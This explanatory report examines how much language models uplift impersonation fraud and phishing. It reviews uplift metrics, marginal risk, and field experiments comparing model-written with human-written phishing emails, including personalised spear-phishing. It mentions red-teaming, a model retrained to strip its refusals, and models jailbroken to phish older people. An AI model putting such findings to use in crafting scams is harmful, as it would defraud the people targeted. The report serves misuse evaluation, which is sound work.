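# Measuring how much language models uplift impersonation and fraud

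## What counts as uplift in impersonation and fraud?

Impersonation fraud is the crime of posing as someone the victim trusts, such as a bank, a colleague or a romantic partner, to get money or confidential data. Much of the work is writing messages to strangers and replying to those who answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently in many languages and can keep a conversation going, which makes them obviously useful to fraudsters. It is harder to say how much they add, because fraudsters already made good money before these models existed, using copied templates, search engines and hired labour.

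Researchers use *uplift* to mean the difference a model makes to an attacker's success, speed, scale or cost, compared with a stated *baseline*, which is what the attacker would achieve without the model. A convincing scam email from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of uplift by itself. Measuring uplift also requires showing what the same attacker would have sent without the chatbot, and how well it would have worked.

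### The basic terms

NIST, the US standards institute, defines phishing as an attempt to acquire sensitive data through a fraudulent email or website in which the perpetrator poses as a legitimate business or reputable person. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people, such as a false parcel notice to a hundred thousand addresses. Spear-phishing tailors the message to one recipient. For example, a scientist who has just given a talk might get an invitation that mentions the talk and links to a false login page. The *Phishing* entry from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, also counts messages aimed at a whole company or industry as spear-phishing. The narrower definition is more useful for measuring what personalisation adds.

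In business email compromise (BEC), someone poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to make an organisation send money or data. The FBI page *Business Email Compromise* describes a typical case in which an assistant gets a request, apparently from the chief executive, to buy dozens of gift cards as staff rewards and send the serial numbers. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put reported losses at $3 billion in 2025. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) explains that the criminal has often broken into a genuine account first. The message then comes from the right address, so good prose matters less.

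Impersonation is a wider category than style mimicry. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) describes impersonation as posing as a trusted person or organisation to persuade a target to act. Its cases include Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group whose members posed as a Japanese diplomat. A name and a plausible address may be enough to impersonate someone. Style mimicry also imitates how a particular person or organisation writes, as when a fraudster copies a manager's short sentences and usual sign-off.

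### The stages of a fraud

To commit fraud, a criminal chooses targets, researches them, sends a first message, keeps up a conversation, gets the payment, and then has to move the money out of reach. A model could help at each stage, but more at some than others.

When choosing targets, fraudsters look for people who have money and might hand it over. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which criminals court a victim for weeks before steering them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Workers in these operations collect a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few exchanges, and the team drops the poor prospects. A model could do this sorting. It could also speed up research on targets, which matters most for spear-phishing and BEC, where the attacker needs to know who approves payments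 and which suppliers the firm uses. But better writing does not provide the email domains and other infrastructure that, as MITRE notes, impersonators also need.

A model's fluency is most apparent in the first message, where the model can remove language errors and tailor each text with little effort. Fluency only partly determines whether the message arrives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing defences such as email filters catch phishing from both human and machine writers.

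Most of the labour in scams goes into conversation. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in a Myanmar scam compound and found that 87% handled first contact and trust-building. The other 13% extracted the money, laundered it, ran the technical systems and managed the other staff. So a model that could hold the conversations might replace about 260 workers in that division, even if it won no more victims than they did. However, the 87% is a share of headcount and doesn't directly measure profit.

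At the payment stage, the fraudster has to get past outside checks, such as a bank's fraud controls or a colleague who phones to confirm. Romance-baiting groups hand the victim to senior operators at this point. Moving the money afterwards depends on bank accounts, accomplices and exchanges, and text generation helps least with this step.

### Difference, ratio and the success formula

Uplift in success can be measured as a difference or a ratio. The difference is the number of successes with the model minus the number without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio: U = performance of the human with AI ÷ performance of the human alone. A U of 1 means no gain, and a U of 5 means performance is five times as high with AI. The ratio has no units, so it can be used to compare tasks with different scoring, but it doesn't show scale. Going from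 one victim to three gives the same U as going from a thousand to three thousand.

The ratio U also becomes infinite when the baseline is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has let someone do something they could not do at all. That makes sense for their example of a novice trying to synthesise a virus, but it will seldom apply to fraud, because almost anyone can copy an old scam email. They also suggest that studies have enough participants to detect a U of 5 or more. That target suits rare catastrophes better than a high-volume crime like fraud, where a U of 1.2 could mean a great many extra victims.

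A simple formula connects the message to the outcome:

**expected successes = messages sent × share delivered × share responding × share of responders who pay**

In an invented example, a scammer sends 10,000 messages and 90% arrive. If 4% of recipients respond and 2% of responders pay, that gives 360 responders and 7.2 expected successes. If a model raises the response rate to 10% and nothing else changes, there are 900 responders and 18 expected successes. The difference is 10.8 and the ratio is 2.5. The terms multiply whatever their values, so a given proportional gain in any one of them has the same effect on the total.

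The assumption that nothing else changes is a large one. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites the security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write crude emails on purpose, because only the most susceptible people answer them. A more convincing message would also attract sceptics who drop out later. If the response rate rose from 4% to 10% but the share of responders who pay fell from 2% to 0.8%, the expected number of victims would stay at 7.2, and the scammer would have to conduct 540 more conversations. An experiment that measured only clicks would still record a large success.

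### What the answer depends on

Keep the model's result fixed at 18 successes and vary only the alternative. The response rates below are again illustrative.

| What the attacker would otherwise use | Response rate | Successes | Difference made by the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, and no command of the victim's language | 0% | 0 | +18 | undefined |
| A search engine | 3% | 5.4 | +12.6 | 3.3 |
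| A ready-made template | 4% | 7.2 | +10.8 | 2.5 |
| An older language model | 8% | 14.4 | +3.6 | 1.25 |
| A skilled human writer | 12% | 21.6 | −3.6 | 0.83 |

The same model on the same task can be a large improvement or a step backwards, depending on the baseline. The last row also shows why success cannot be the only measure. A skilled writer who spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 messages would need about 1,670 hours. A model that did slightly worse in a fraction of the time would still be attractive, and its uplift would be in cost and scale.

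Organisations do not agree on which of these comparisons "uplift" refers to. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI institute uses it for help to bad actors in causing real-world harm. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant changes between versions of a model. The researchers add that "uplift" implies a gain, whereas the statistician's "treatment effect" can be negative, as in the bottom row above.

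Uplift depends as much on the attacker as on the tool. A novice who would otherwise send a clumsy template may get the full gain in response rate but have no way to collect the money. An expert may write no better with a model but finish sooner. An organised group already has a high baseline. The compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied give new workers scripts, personas and formal training, so people with no experience can start quickly. A model mainly reduces the number of workers such a group has to house and control.

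Tests that look only at model output miss how much uplift depends on who receives it. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for three types of criminal: a lone actor without technical skills, a lone actor with them, and an organised group. The type barely affected how much help the models gave, but the same answer can help one of these criminals a great deal and another not at all.

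To separate the person's contribution from the AI's, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three experimental conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition is especially informative for fraud, because if the model does as well alone as with an operator, the number of attacks no longer depends on how many people a gang can hire or coerce.

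### When a later stage is the bottleneck

The formula assumes that the criminal group can handle every responder and bank every payment. If the group had only enough accounts to collect from seven victims per campaign, using the model instead of the template would raise its expected successes from 7.2 to 18 but produce no gain, because it would collect from seven either way. If it could collect from twelve, the gain would be 4.8 victims rather than 10.8.

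Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argue that online bank fraud worked much like this. They focus on the money mule, an often unwitting accomplice who receives stolen funds and passes them on. In their example, $100 goes from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $10 and wires $90 to the criminal. When the victim complains, the bank reverses the first transfer but cannot reverse the second. The victim gets the $100 back, the mule loses $90, and the criminal needs a new mule. Stolen account details sold for around 5% of face value or less, which Florêncio and Herley take as a sign that criminals had more accounts than they could drain. If they are right, better phishing would only have added to the surplus of stolen accounts.

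Their argument concerns stolen passwords and rests on US banking rules and payment habits of about 2010. In BEC the victim orders the transfer, so a bank has less reason to treat it as unauthorised. IC3 reported that in 2023 more BEC money went straight to accounts at payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges. Those routes may have eased the shortage, but it is unclear by how much.

Bottlenecks can also occur earlier. Industry counts of phishing attacks, cited by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, rose gradually until March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, and then dropped suddenly. The body that compiled the counts attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that these operations were probably not limited by the work of writing emails, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. One episode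 from 2023 cannot settle the question, and it has little bearing on romance-baiting, which may well be limited by the number of people available to talk to victims.

### Four things that evidence can show

People arguing about fraud uplift often conflate what a model can write, what it will write when asked, what works on people, and what criminals do. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the next.

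Mai and colleagues ran 20,088 evaluations on fourteen models and graded the answers for usability from 1 (refusal) to 6. Their results show the gap between what models can do and what they agree to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong commercial model of 2025, had a predicted average of 1.45 when the requests sounded harmless, compared with 3.26 for a version of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B retrained to remove its refusals. The small model scored higher mostly because of differences in safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers use to prevent misuse, and not because it wrote better. Across all models, 88.5% of answers were refusals or generic information. That figure describes models with their safeguards largely intact, under low-effort attempts to get help, so it does not measure the most they could produce. The study also did not test the models against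 web search. Experts judged what a search would have turned up, so the conclusion of "relatively minimal uplift" depends on their estimate of the baseline.

Text that is usable in a scam may still fail to deceive its readers. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, usually ends when the output appears, before anyone learns whether a person could use it. Researchers need human recipients to find out what works, such as employees who get simulated phishing messages at work or volunteers who chat for a week with a partner they believe is human. Even then, researchers usually measure a stand-in, such as a click or compliance with a harmless request, because they cannot ethically take people's savings.

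Criminals may ignore a tool that works or adopt one that adds little. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect adoption to depend on whether a tool cuts costs, allows larger operations, requires little skill and gets past defences. Phishing emails written by models seemed to meet all four conditions, yet in early 2025 the pair judged actual adoption to be low. By the end of that year, Gressel and colleagues, drawing on interviews with 145 insiders, reported wide use of language models inside scam organisations. Wide use doesn't establish uplift, because nobody can observe how the same gang would have done in the same month without the model.

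### Uplift and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk from releasing one more model, given the models and tools already available. It differs from uplift in its baseline and its scope. In the table above, the new model gives an attacker 10.8 more successes than a template would, but releasing it adds only 3.6 if the attacker already has the older model. Marginal risk can also exceed uplift, because it covers more than how well the model performs. A downloadable copy of an existing commercial model would write no better than the original, but its developer could not monitor its use or withdraw it, so the release might still add risk.

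Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for such judgements in which evaluators assess existing risks and defences before assessing what a model adds. They applied it to a 2023 study in which Julian Hazell used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate spear-phishing messages for more than 600 British Members of Parliament, and found no evidence of marginal risk from open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. They said this did not make the study wrong. It showed what models could write but did not compare that with what attackers already had. Most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

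Developers also choose different baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which they mean. Google's policy does specify a baseline in a footnote, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which says that the company measures misuse "relative to a baseline without generative AI".

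The choice matters more with every release. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases accumulate unnoticed. If four successive models each raised successes by 25% over the one before, the template's 7.2 would rise to about 17.6. Each developer could truthfully report a modest marginal change even though the attacker's success rate had more than doubled.

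## Do more people click when a model writes the phishing email?

The most direct way to look for uplift in phishing is to send some people an email written by a human and others an email written by a model, then compare the click rates, meaning the share of recipients who open the link. Many companies already send their staff simulated phishing emails as training, so researchers can often run this comparison as a field experiment on employees who receive the test email among their ordinary work messages.

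The comparison best isolates the effect of the writing when the email is generic or only loosely tailored to its readers. When each message is tailored to one person, the result also depends on how well the attacker researched that person.

### Early tests against human writers

In 2023 X-Force Red, IBM's team of professional hackers, compared a phishing email written by its staff with one written by ChatGPT. The human email got a click rate of 14% and the AI email 11%, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*. Snow Carruthers of X-Force Red attributed the AI email's lower rate to AI's lack of emotional intelligence, but the gap is small enough to be chance. The emails went to about 800 employees of a healthcare company. If half of them got each email, roughly 56 people clicked on the human email and 44 on the AI one, and two equally good emails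 would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4, and more than one baseline. The study divided 112 recruits into four groups. One group got emails that GPT-4 wrote from a few facts about the recipient, and 30–44% clicked. Another got emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, and 69–79% clicked. The control group got ordinary phishing emails from online databases of real attacks, and 19–28% clicked. The fourth group got emails made with both GPT-4 and the V-Triad, and the 2023 preprint, *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, reports that 43–81% clicked.

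GPT-4's uplift here depends on which human emails are the baseline. Its click rate was between 1.1 and 2.3 times that of the recycled phishing emails, but about half that of the V-Triad emails. These figures are rough. If the four groups were equal, each had 28 people, so one person's click would move a group's rate by 3.6 points. The hybrid range is so wide that adding GPT-4 may have left the experts' method as strong as before or weakened it considerably.

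*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a later experiment on 101 volunteers, found a 54% click rate for both fully automated emails and those written by human experts, but the emails were personalised.

### Large experiments inside organisations

In a much larger study, Marie Weinz and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to randomly chosen employees of three companies based mainly in Central Europe: a hospitality firm with fewer than 250 staff, a financial firm with about 1,500, and a manufacturer with more than 30,000. The emails went out in April and May 2024. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was free at the time, because criminals might not pay for GPT-4. The model used public information about each company to write an invitation to a staff survey, and the researchers added logos and images. For comparison, they sent different employees an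 alert they had written themselves, which said the recipient's account was blocked until they set up an extra login check.

At the financial firm, 125 of the 397 people who opened the model's survey email clicked (31.5%), compared with 12 of the 312 who opened the alert (3.9%). At the manufacturer, the survey email had the lower click rate, with 499 of 11,025 readers clicking (4.5%) compared with 936 of 11,538 for the alert (8.1%). At the hospitality firm, 8 of 12 readers clicked in the survey email and 2 of 9 in the alert, but those numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Across all three companies, the survey email had a lower click rate than the alert (5.5% against 8.0%), but the manufacturer received 97% of the survey emails, so the pooled result is largely that company's.

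The same model, used in the same way, did eight times as well as the human email in one company and about half as well in another. We can't credit either result to authorship alone, because the emails also differed in topic. The alert threatened people with the loss of an account, while the survey asked for a small favour. Staff who have practised on fake login alerts may recognise the next one but still trust a survey.

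Weinz and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between buttons and QR codes. Two versions of the alert had the same text and design, except that one had a button and the other a QR code, and their click rates were almost the same (8.0% and 7.8%). Nearly all the QR emails came from an exercise that the manufacturer had run itself in January 2024, and the researchers designed their alert for that company to match it. The model's survey invitation had no matching human-written version. Each company also received only one email written by the model. With thousands of recipients, the researchers could measure precisely how well that email did, but not how much better or worse the model's next attempt would have been.

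Weinz and colleagues also recorded who entered a password on the fake login page. At the financial firm, 9 of the 12 people who clicked in the alert entered one, compared with 59 of the 125 who clicked in the survey email. People who expect a survey may be put off by a login page. Counting only clicks would have overstated the model's lead at that firm, which fell from about eight times the human rate for clicks to about five times for passwords.

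Nathan Sniegowski's master's thesis at Marquette University (2025) is of similar scale, with 23,743 recipients. It compared human-written emails with generic ones written by fine-tuned models, meaning models with extra training for a particular task. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues) summarises the thesis as finding that the models' emails often appeared more credible because they were relevant and polished. That finding alone does not establish a higher click rate, because appearing credible is only part of getting a click.

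In Czybik and colleagues' own experiment, at a German university, a generic email from GPT-4o got a click rate of 3.7%, against 4.1% for a human-written template. That difference could easily be chance. The topics happened to be much the same as in the three-company experiment, with a survey invitation from the model and a password reset from the human. With that pairing, the model's email has now done much better than the human's in one case, clearly worse in another and about the same in a third. At another university, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) found models' emails at least as effective as those of professional communications staff.

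### Hoxhunt's contest with its own red team

Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) makes the boldest claim that models have overtaken skilled people. Hoxhunt sells phishing training, and its red team writes simulated attacks for customers' employees. In March 2023, the company gave ChatGPT 3.5 and the red team the same prompt. Users fell for 4.2% of the human emails and 2.9% of the AI emails, making the AI 31% less effective. By November 2024, Hoxhunt had replaced the single prompt with an AI agent that it kept refining, and the rates were 2.3% for the humans and 2.1% for the agent. In March 2025, the agent did better than the humans for the first time. Its rate was 2.78%, which was 24% higher than their 2.25%.

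Hoxhunt describes this as a 55% improvement, which it gets by adding the 31% deficit to the 24% lead. But a slightly smaller share of users fell for the AI emails in 2025 than in 2023, and the share who fell for the human emails dropped to a little over half its former level. If the human rate had stayed at 4.2%, the 2025 agent would still have trailed by a third. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) interprets the decline in the human rate as a sign that users had become almost twice as good at spotting human-written phishing emails. Hoxhunt warns against comparing the 2023 rates with later ones because the method changed. That change also weakens the evidence for the trend, since the swing from −31% to +24% starts from the 2023 round.

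The change from November 2024 to March 2025 is better evidence. Hoxhunt used the same general method in both rounds, and the human rate hardly moved while the agent's rose by about a third. In the earlier round, the agent did better than people against novices but worse against users with more than six months of training. In the later round, it did at least as well as people against users at every skill level. Some of that gain probably came from Hoxhunt's continued work on its prompts rather than from better models, although a well-organised gang could do the same.

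Hoxhunt discloses that the agent sent 70,000 emails in each of these two rounds, to users selected from a pool of 2.5 million, and that the agent had information about recipients, including their role and country. Hoxhunt does not name the model behind the agent, say how many emails the red team sent, or explain how it decided which users got which kind. It also doesn't make clear whether the red team could tailor its emails to role and country too. If the red team could not, part of the agent's lead came from tailoring. The agent both wrote new attacks and improved existing human ones, and Hoxhunt reports a single rate for both, so some of the agent's successes may have started as emails written by a person.

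Hoxhunt also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent as part of its training product and ends its write-up with an advertisement for it. All the recipients were already Hoxhunt users, so we can't tell from the contest how either kind of email would do against people with different training or none. Osterman Research suggested repeating the contest with employees trained in other ways.

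Even taken at face value, the agent's lead in March 2025 was about five extra clicks per thousand emails. That would matter to a criminal who sends millions, but it is much smaller than the eightfold gap at the financial firm.

The latest round appears to be from March 2025. Hoxhunt's 2026 report tracks how much real phishing was written by AI, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds*. A newer experiment, Maroni (2026), compared personalised model-written emails with a generic one, so it tests personalisation. The newest model named in any of the generic comparisons above is GPT-4o, from 2024, which is far weaker than the models of December 2026. A stronger model might choose better pretexts, but models already wrote fluent emails in 2023, so it is uncertain how much the progress since then would increase clicks on a generic message.

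### Older volunteers

Most of these experiments tested employees or other recruits without selecting for age, but many fraudsters target older people. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails written by AI models, 268 in all. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, each on one email, so 4.5% of the emails got a click.

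One of the twelve was an 85-year-old retired physician. He told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, and that his bank had declined the transaction.

Meta's model drew 8 clicks from 91 messages, xAI's Grok drew 3 from 83, and Anthropic's Claude drew 1 from 22. DeepSeek's model drew none from 40, and OpenAI's drew none from 33. There are too few clicks to rank the models. A model whose emails worked at the average rate would still draw no clicks from 33 messages more than a fifth of the time. The models also wrote different emails, which makes them harder to compare.

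The experiment shows that AI-written emails can fool older people, but it can't show uplift because nobody received a human-written email for comparison. A template copied from an old scam might have fooled five of the volunteers, or twenty. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their figure is lower than it would be in real life, since the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and got several messages within a few days.

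### Why click rates from different studies don't compare

The table sets the generic and lightly tailored comparisons side by side. The ratio is the model's click rate divided by the human one.

| Experiment | Model and year of test | Human-written email | Human | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | ChatGPT, 2023 | By IBM's hackers | 14% | 11% | 0.79 |
| Heiding, Schneier and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | Existing phishing emails | 19–28% | 30–44% | 1.1–2.3 |
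| Heiding, Schneier and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | V-Triad emails | 69–79% | 30–44% | 0.4–0.6 |
| Weinz and colleagues, financial firm | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 | Account alert | 3.9% | 31.5% | 8.2 |
| Weinz and colleagues, manufacturer | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 | Account alert | 8.1% | 4.5% | 0.56 |
| Czybik and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024–25 | Password reset | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.91 |
| Hoxhunt | ChatGPT 3.5, 2023 | By its red team | 4.2% | 2.9% | 0.69 |
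| Hoxhunt | Its own agent, March 2025 | By its red team | 2.25% | 2.78% | 1.24 |

The click rate for model-written phishing emails fell from as much as 44% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 2.78% for Hoxhunt's agent in 2025, but the rate for human-written emails fell just as far. The two experiments tested different people under different conditions, so the drop doesn't show that AI phishing became less effective.

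The topic of the email and the kind of organisation make a large difference by themselves. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analysed more than 68,000 emails delivered in simulations at 36 organisations over three years, and found significant disparities, including between industry sectors. Results vary even within one institution. At Czybik and colleagues' university, two earlier campaigns with human-written password emails had click rates of 5.3% among scientific staff and 7.0% among other staff, and a similar human-written email in the later experiment had a rate of 4.1%. The differences between these three rates are much larger than the difference between the 4.1% and the rate for GPT-4o's email.

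Training and warnings also affect click rates. Hoxhunt's users regularly practise on simulated phishing. The university warned its staff about the exercise a week before the first email and gave them training material. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them, so they regard their own rates as a lower bound.

Volunteers have agreed to take part in a study and may be expecting its emails, while employees in a workplace simulation usually know only that their company runs such tests from time to time. This could make volunteers wary, as Heiding and Lermen suppose, or readier to open a link they would otherwise ignore.

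Most of these experiments largely bypass spam filters. The university put the researchers' server on its filter's list of approved senders. Weinz and colleagues needed the hospitality firm to do the same after Gmail sent their trial messages to the junk folder and other providers blocked them entirely. A criminal's server would not be approved in this way. However, when Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's filter, it flagged only one. Experiments of this kind measure how people respond to emails that arrive, but not how many would arrive, which is a separate term in the formula for expected successes.

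Finally, researchers divide clicks by different totals. Weinz and colleagues count only people who opened the email, which gives a click rate of 31.5% for the model's emails at the financial firm. Dividing the same 125 clicks by all 589 emails sent gives 21.2%. Czybik and colleagues divide by delivered emails for their generic messages. If they had divided by sent emails, GPT-4o's rate would have been 3.0% instead of 3.7%, partly because a fifth of those messages never reached a working address.

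Comparing the two emails within one experiment removes most of these problems, since both go to similar people under the same conditions. This makes the ratios in the table more informative than the rates, but they still range from 0.4 to 8.2, and neither kind of email consistently gets more clicks. An attacker who can already copy a decent template has little reason to expect many more clicks from a generic email just because a model wrote it. Someone who cannot write the victim's language has more to gain, but none of these experiments used emails written by such a person without help as the baseline.

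## How much does automated personalisation add?

To tailor a phishing email, somebody has to look up the recipient's job, colleagues or latest project and write a separate message. That work has kept tailored phishing, or spear-phishing, rare. Barracuda Networks, a security company that Czybik and colleagues cite, found that spear-phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. Attackers presumably save tailored emails for valuable targets, so these figures don't show how much the tailoring itself helps.

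A language model could do both the research and the writing, so an attacker would no longer have to choose between tailoring messages and sending a lot of them. Measuring what this adds requires comparing automated spear-phishing with both generic phishing and spear-phishing by people. Two experiments made both comparisons. In both, automated spear-phishing got more clicks than generic phishing, but the results differed on whether it matched spear-phishing by people.

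### A tie with human experts

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues) describes an experiment from late 2024. The researchers recruited 101 volunteers through flyers and mailing lists at universities. Volunteers named their university and field when they signed up, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not mention phishing or say that they would record clicks.

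The researchers assigned the volunteers at random to four groups. The control group got an adapted spam email. The researchers wrote the second group's email themselves, using the V-Triad and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion. For the third group, GPT-4o searched the web for each volunteer and compiled a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual email from it without human help. The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but two of the researchers checked them first and could make changes.

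| Email | Volunteers who clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated, with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper. Each 95% interval is the range of underlying click rates that fit the result reasonably well.

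The automated emails clearly did better than the adapted spam, but how much better is uncertain. The ratio is 4.7, but the control group produced only three clicks, so any ratio from about 1.5 to 14 would fit the data.

The tie with the experts is just as imprecise. The true difference between them and the model could be nearly 30 points in either direction. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large difference between groups, and a sample that can do that may still be much too small to show that two groups are equal.

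Everyone in the experts' group got the same email, addressed by name, which invited people from any discipline to join a research project. Heiding and colleagues call this email semi-personalised, because the experts knew only that their recipients belonged to universities. They call the automated emails hyper-personalised, because those could refer to someone's own projects, interests and collaborators. The tie was therefore between emails that a model wrote for each person and one well-targeted email that experts wrote for the whole group. The experiment did not test what the same experts could have done with 34 minutes per recipient, the average time the researchers took when they did the research and writing by hand for four people.

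A formatting mistake makes the experts' result even harder to interpret. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link covered far more text than the researchers intended. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as planned. If the mistake led more people to click, the planned email's click rate was nearer 38% than 54%, and the model's emails did better than the experts'. But the groups are so small that the difference between them could easily be chance.

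Personalisation may not explain the jump in click rate from 12% to 54%, because the experts' email achieved the same increase with almost no personal detail. The experts' email and the automated email that the paper prints as an example both offered recipients a research opportunity, while the control email advertised a workshop that they would have to pay for. When the researchers asked volunteers to explain their reactions, about 40% of the answers in the two AI groups mentioned personal content as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. So people noticed the personal details, but we can't tell how many would have clicked without them.

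Human editing made no measurable difference. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails in the fourth group, usually by only a word or two, and that group produced 14 clicks, the same number as the fully automated group. If this holds in larger tests, a gang could send more of these emails without hiring more people to check them.

Heiding and colleagues see the tie as a significant improvement on 2023, when models needed human help to match experts. The model's rate was about 17 points above the middle of the range that Heiding, Schneier and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023, while the experts' rate was about 20 points below the middle of the range for the V-Triad. More than half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from the experts' lower rate, which could be due to different emails and volunteers.

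### A human lead at a German university

Czybik and colleagues also tested personalised emails at the German university where they had compared generic ones. Their system started with only email addresses, searched the web for all 7,741 employees and found public information about 4,010 of them. Small open-weight models, with at most 14 billion parameters, summarised this information. A 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-4 then wrote an individual email to each of 3,310 people.

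For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 emails by hand. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing each email, and used the same set of invented senders as the automated system.

The automated emails got a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for GPT-4o's generic email and 4.1% for the human-written generic one. The researcher's personal emails got the highest rate, 24.2% (24 clicks from 99 delivered emails).

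At the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Czybik and colleagues reported that spear-phishing with language models "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing, but their raw counts support a smaller increase.

A minor part of the discrepancy comes from different denominators. The 10.0% rate is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent, but the generic rates are based on emails delivered. Dividing by the 3,177 delivered gives 10.4%, which is slightly better for the model. However, the paper's exact ratio of 2.74 matches a calculation that counts the 99 human-written personal emails together with the automated ones. Without the human-written emails, the ratio is 2.6.

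A more serious problem is that the personalised and generic emails mostly went to different groups of employees. The system could not personalise an email without public information about the recipient, so all 3,731 employees who had none got a generic one. They made up 86% of the recipients of generic emails, and they clicked less than their colleagues did. About a sixth of the emails to this group never arrived, which suggests that some of the others may have reached mailboxes that nobody reads.

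Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, and these people are the right comparison. The table below combines the results for the two generic emails and gives every rate as a share of emails delivered.

| Public information about recipient | Clicked in automated personal email | Clicked in generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
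| None | Not sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | – |
| Least | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Most | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| Everyone with some | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Among comparable people, automated personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, adding 4.5 clicks per hundred emails. The generic emails got only 32 clicks, so the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5. The paper's figure of 2.74 is above that range.

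The gain also depends on which generic email is the baseline. The human-written one got 14 clicks from 283 people in this group (4.9%), so the click rate for the automated personal emails was 2.1 times as high. The one GPT-4o wrote got 18 clicks from 264 people (6.8%), which lowers the ratio to 1.5, and a difference that small could just about be due to chance.

Even the 1.8 figure does not isolate the effect of personal details, because the topics differed too. The personalised emails were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars, while the generic ones were about a survey or a password. A model also chose the senders of the personalised emails to suit the recipients. A conference invitation with no personal details might have narrowed the gap. The figure may also understate the effect, because GPT-4o, which wrote the generic emails, was probably a better writer than the small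 model behind the personalised ones, and the researchers picked the best of its three drafts.

### Why the best-documented people clicked least

The people with the most public information about them were about half as likely as the others to click a link in a personalised email. Czybik and colleagues found this counterintuitive, because more facts should make a message more convincing.

The recipients may have differed between groups. Staff with long profiles probably include many senior academics, who get a lot of unsolicited invitations and may have learned to ignore them. If they were more careful with email in general, they should also have clicked less often in the generic messages, but their click rate there was only slightly lower (5.5%, compared with 6.0% for the other two groups). However, ten clicks are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and someone who is tired of conference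 invitations might still fill in a staff survey.

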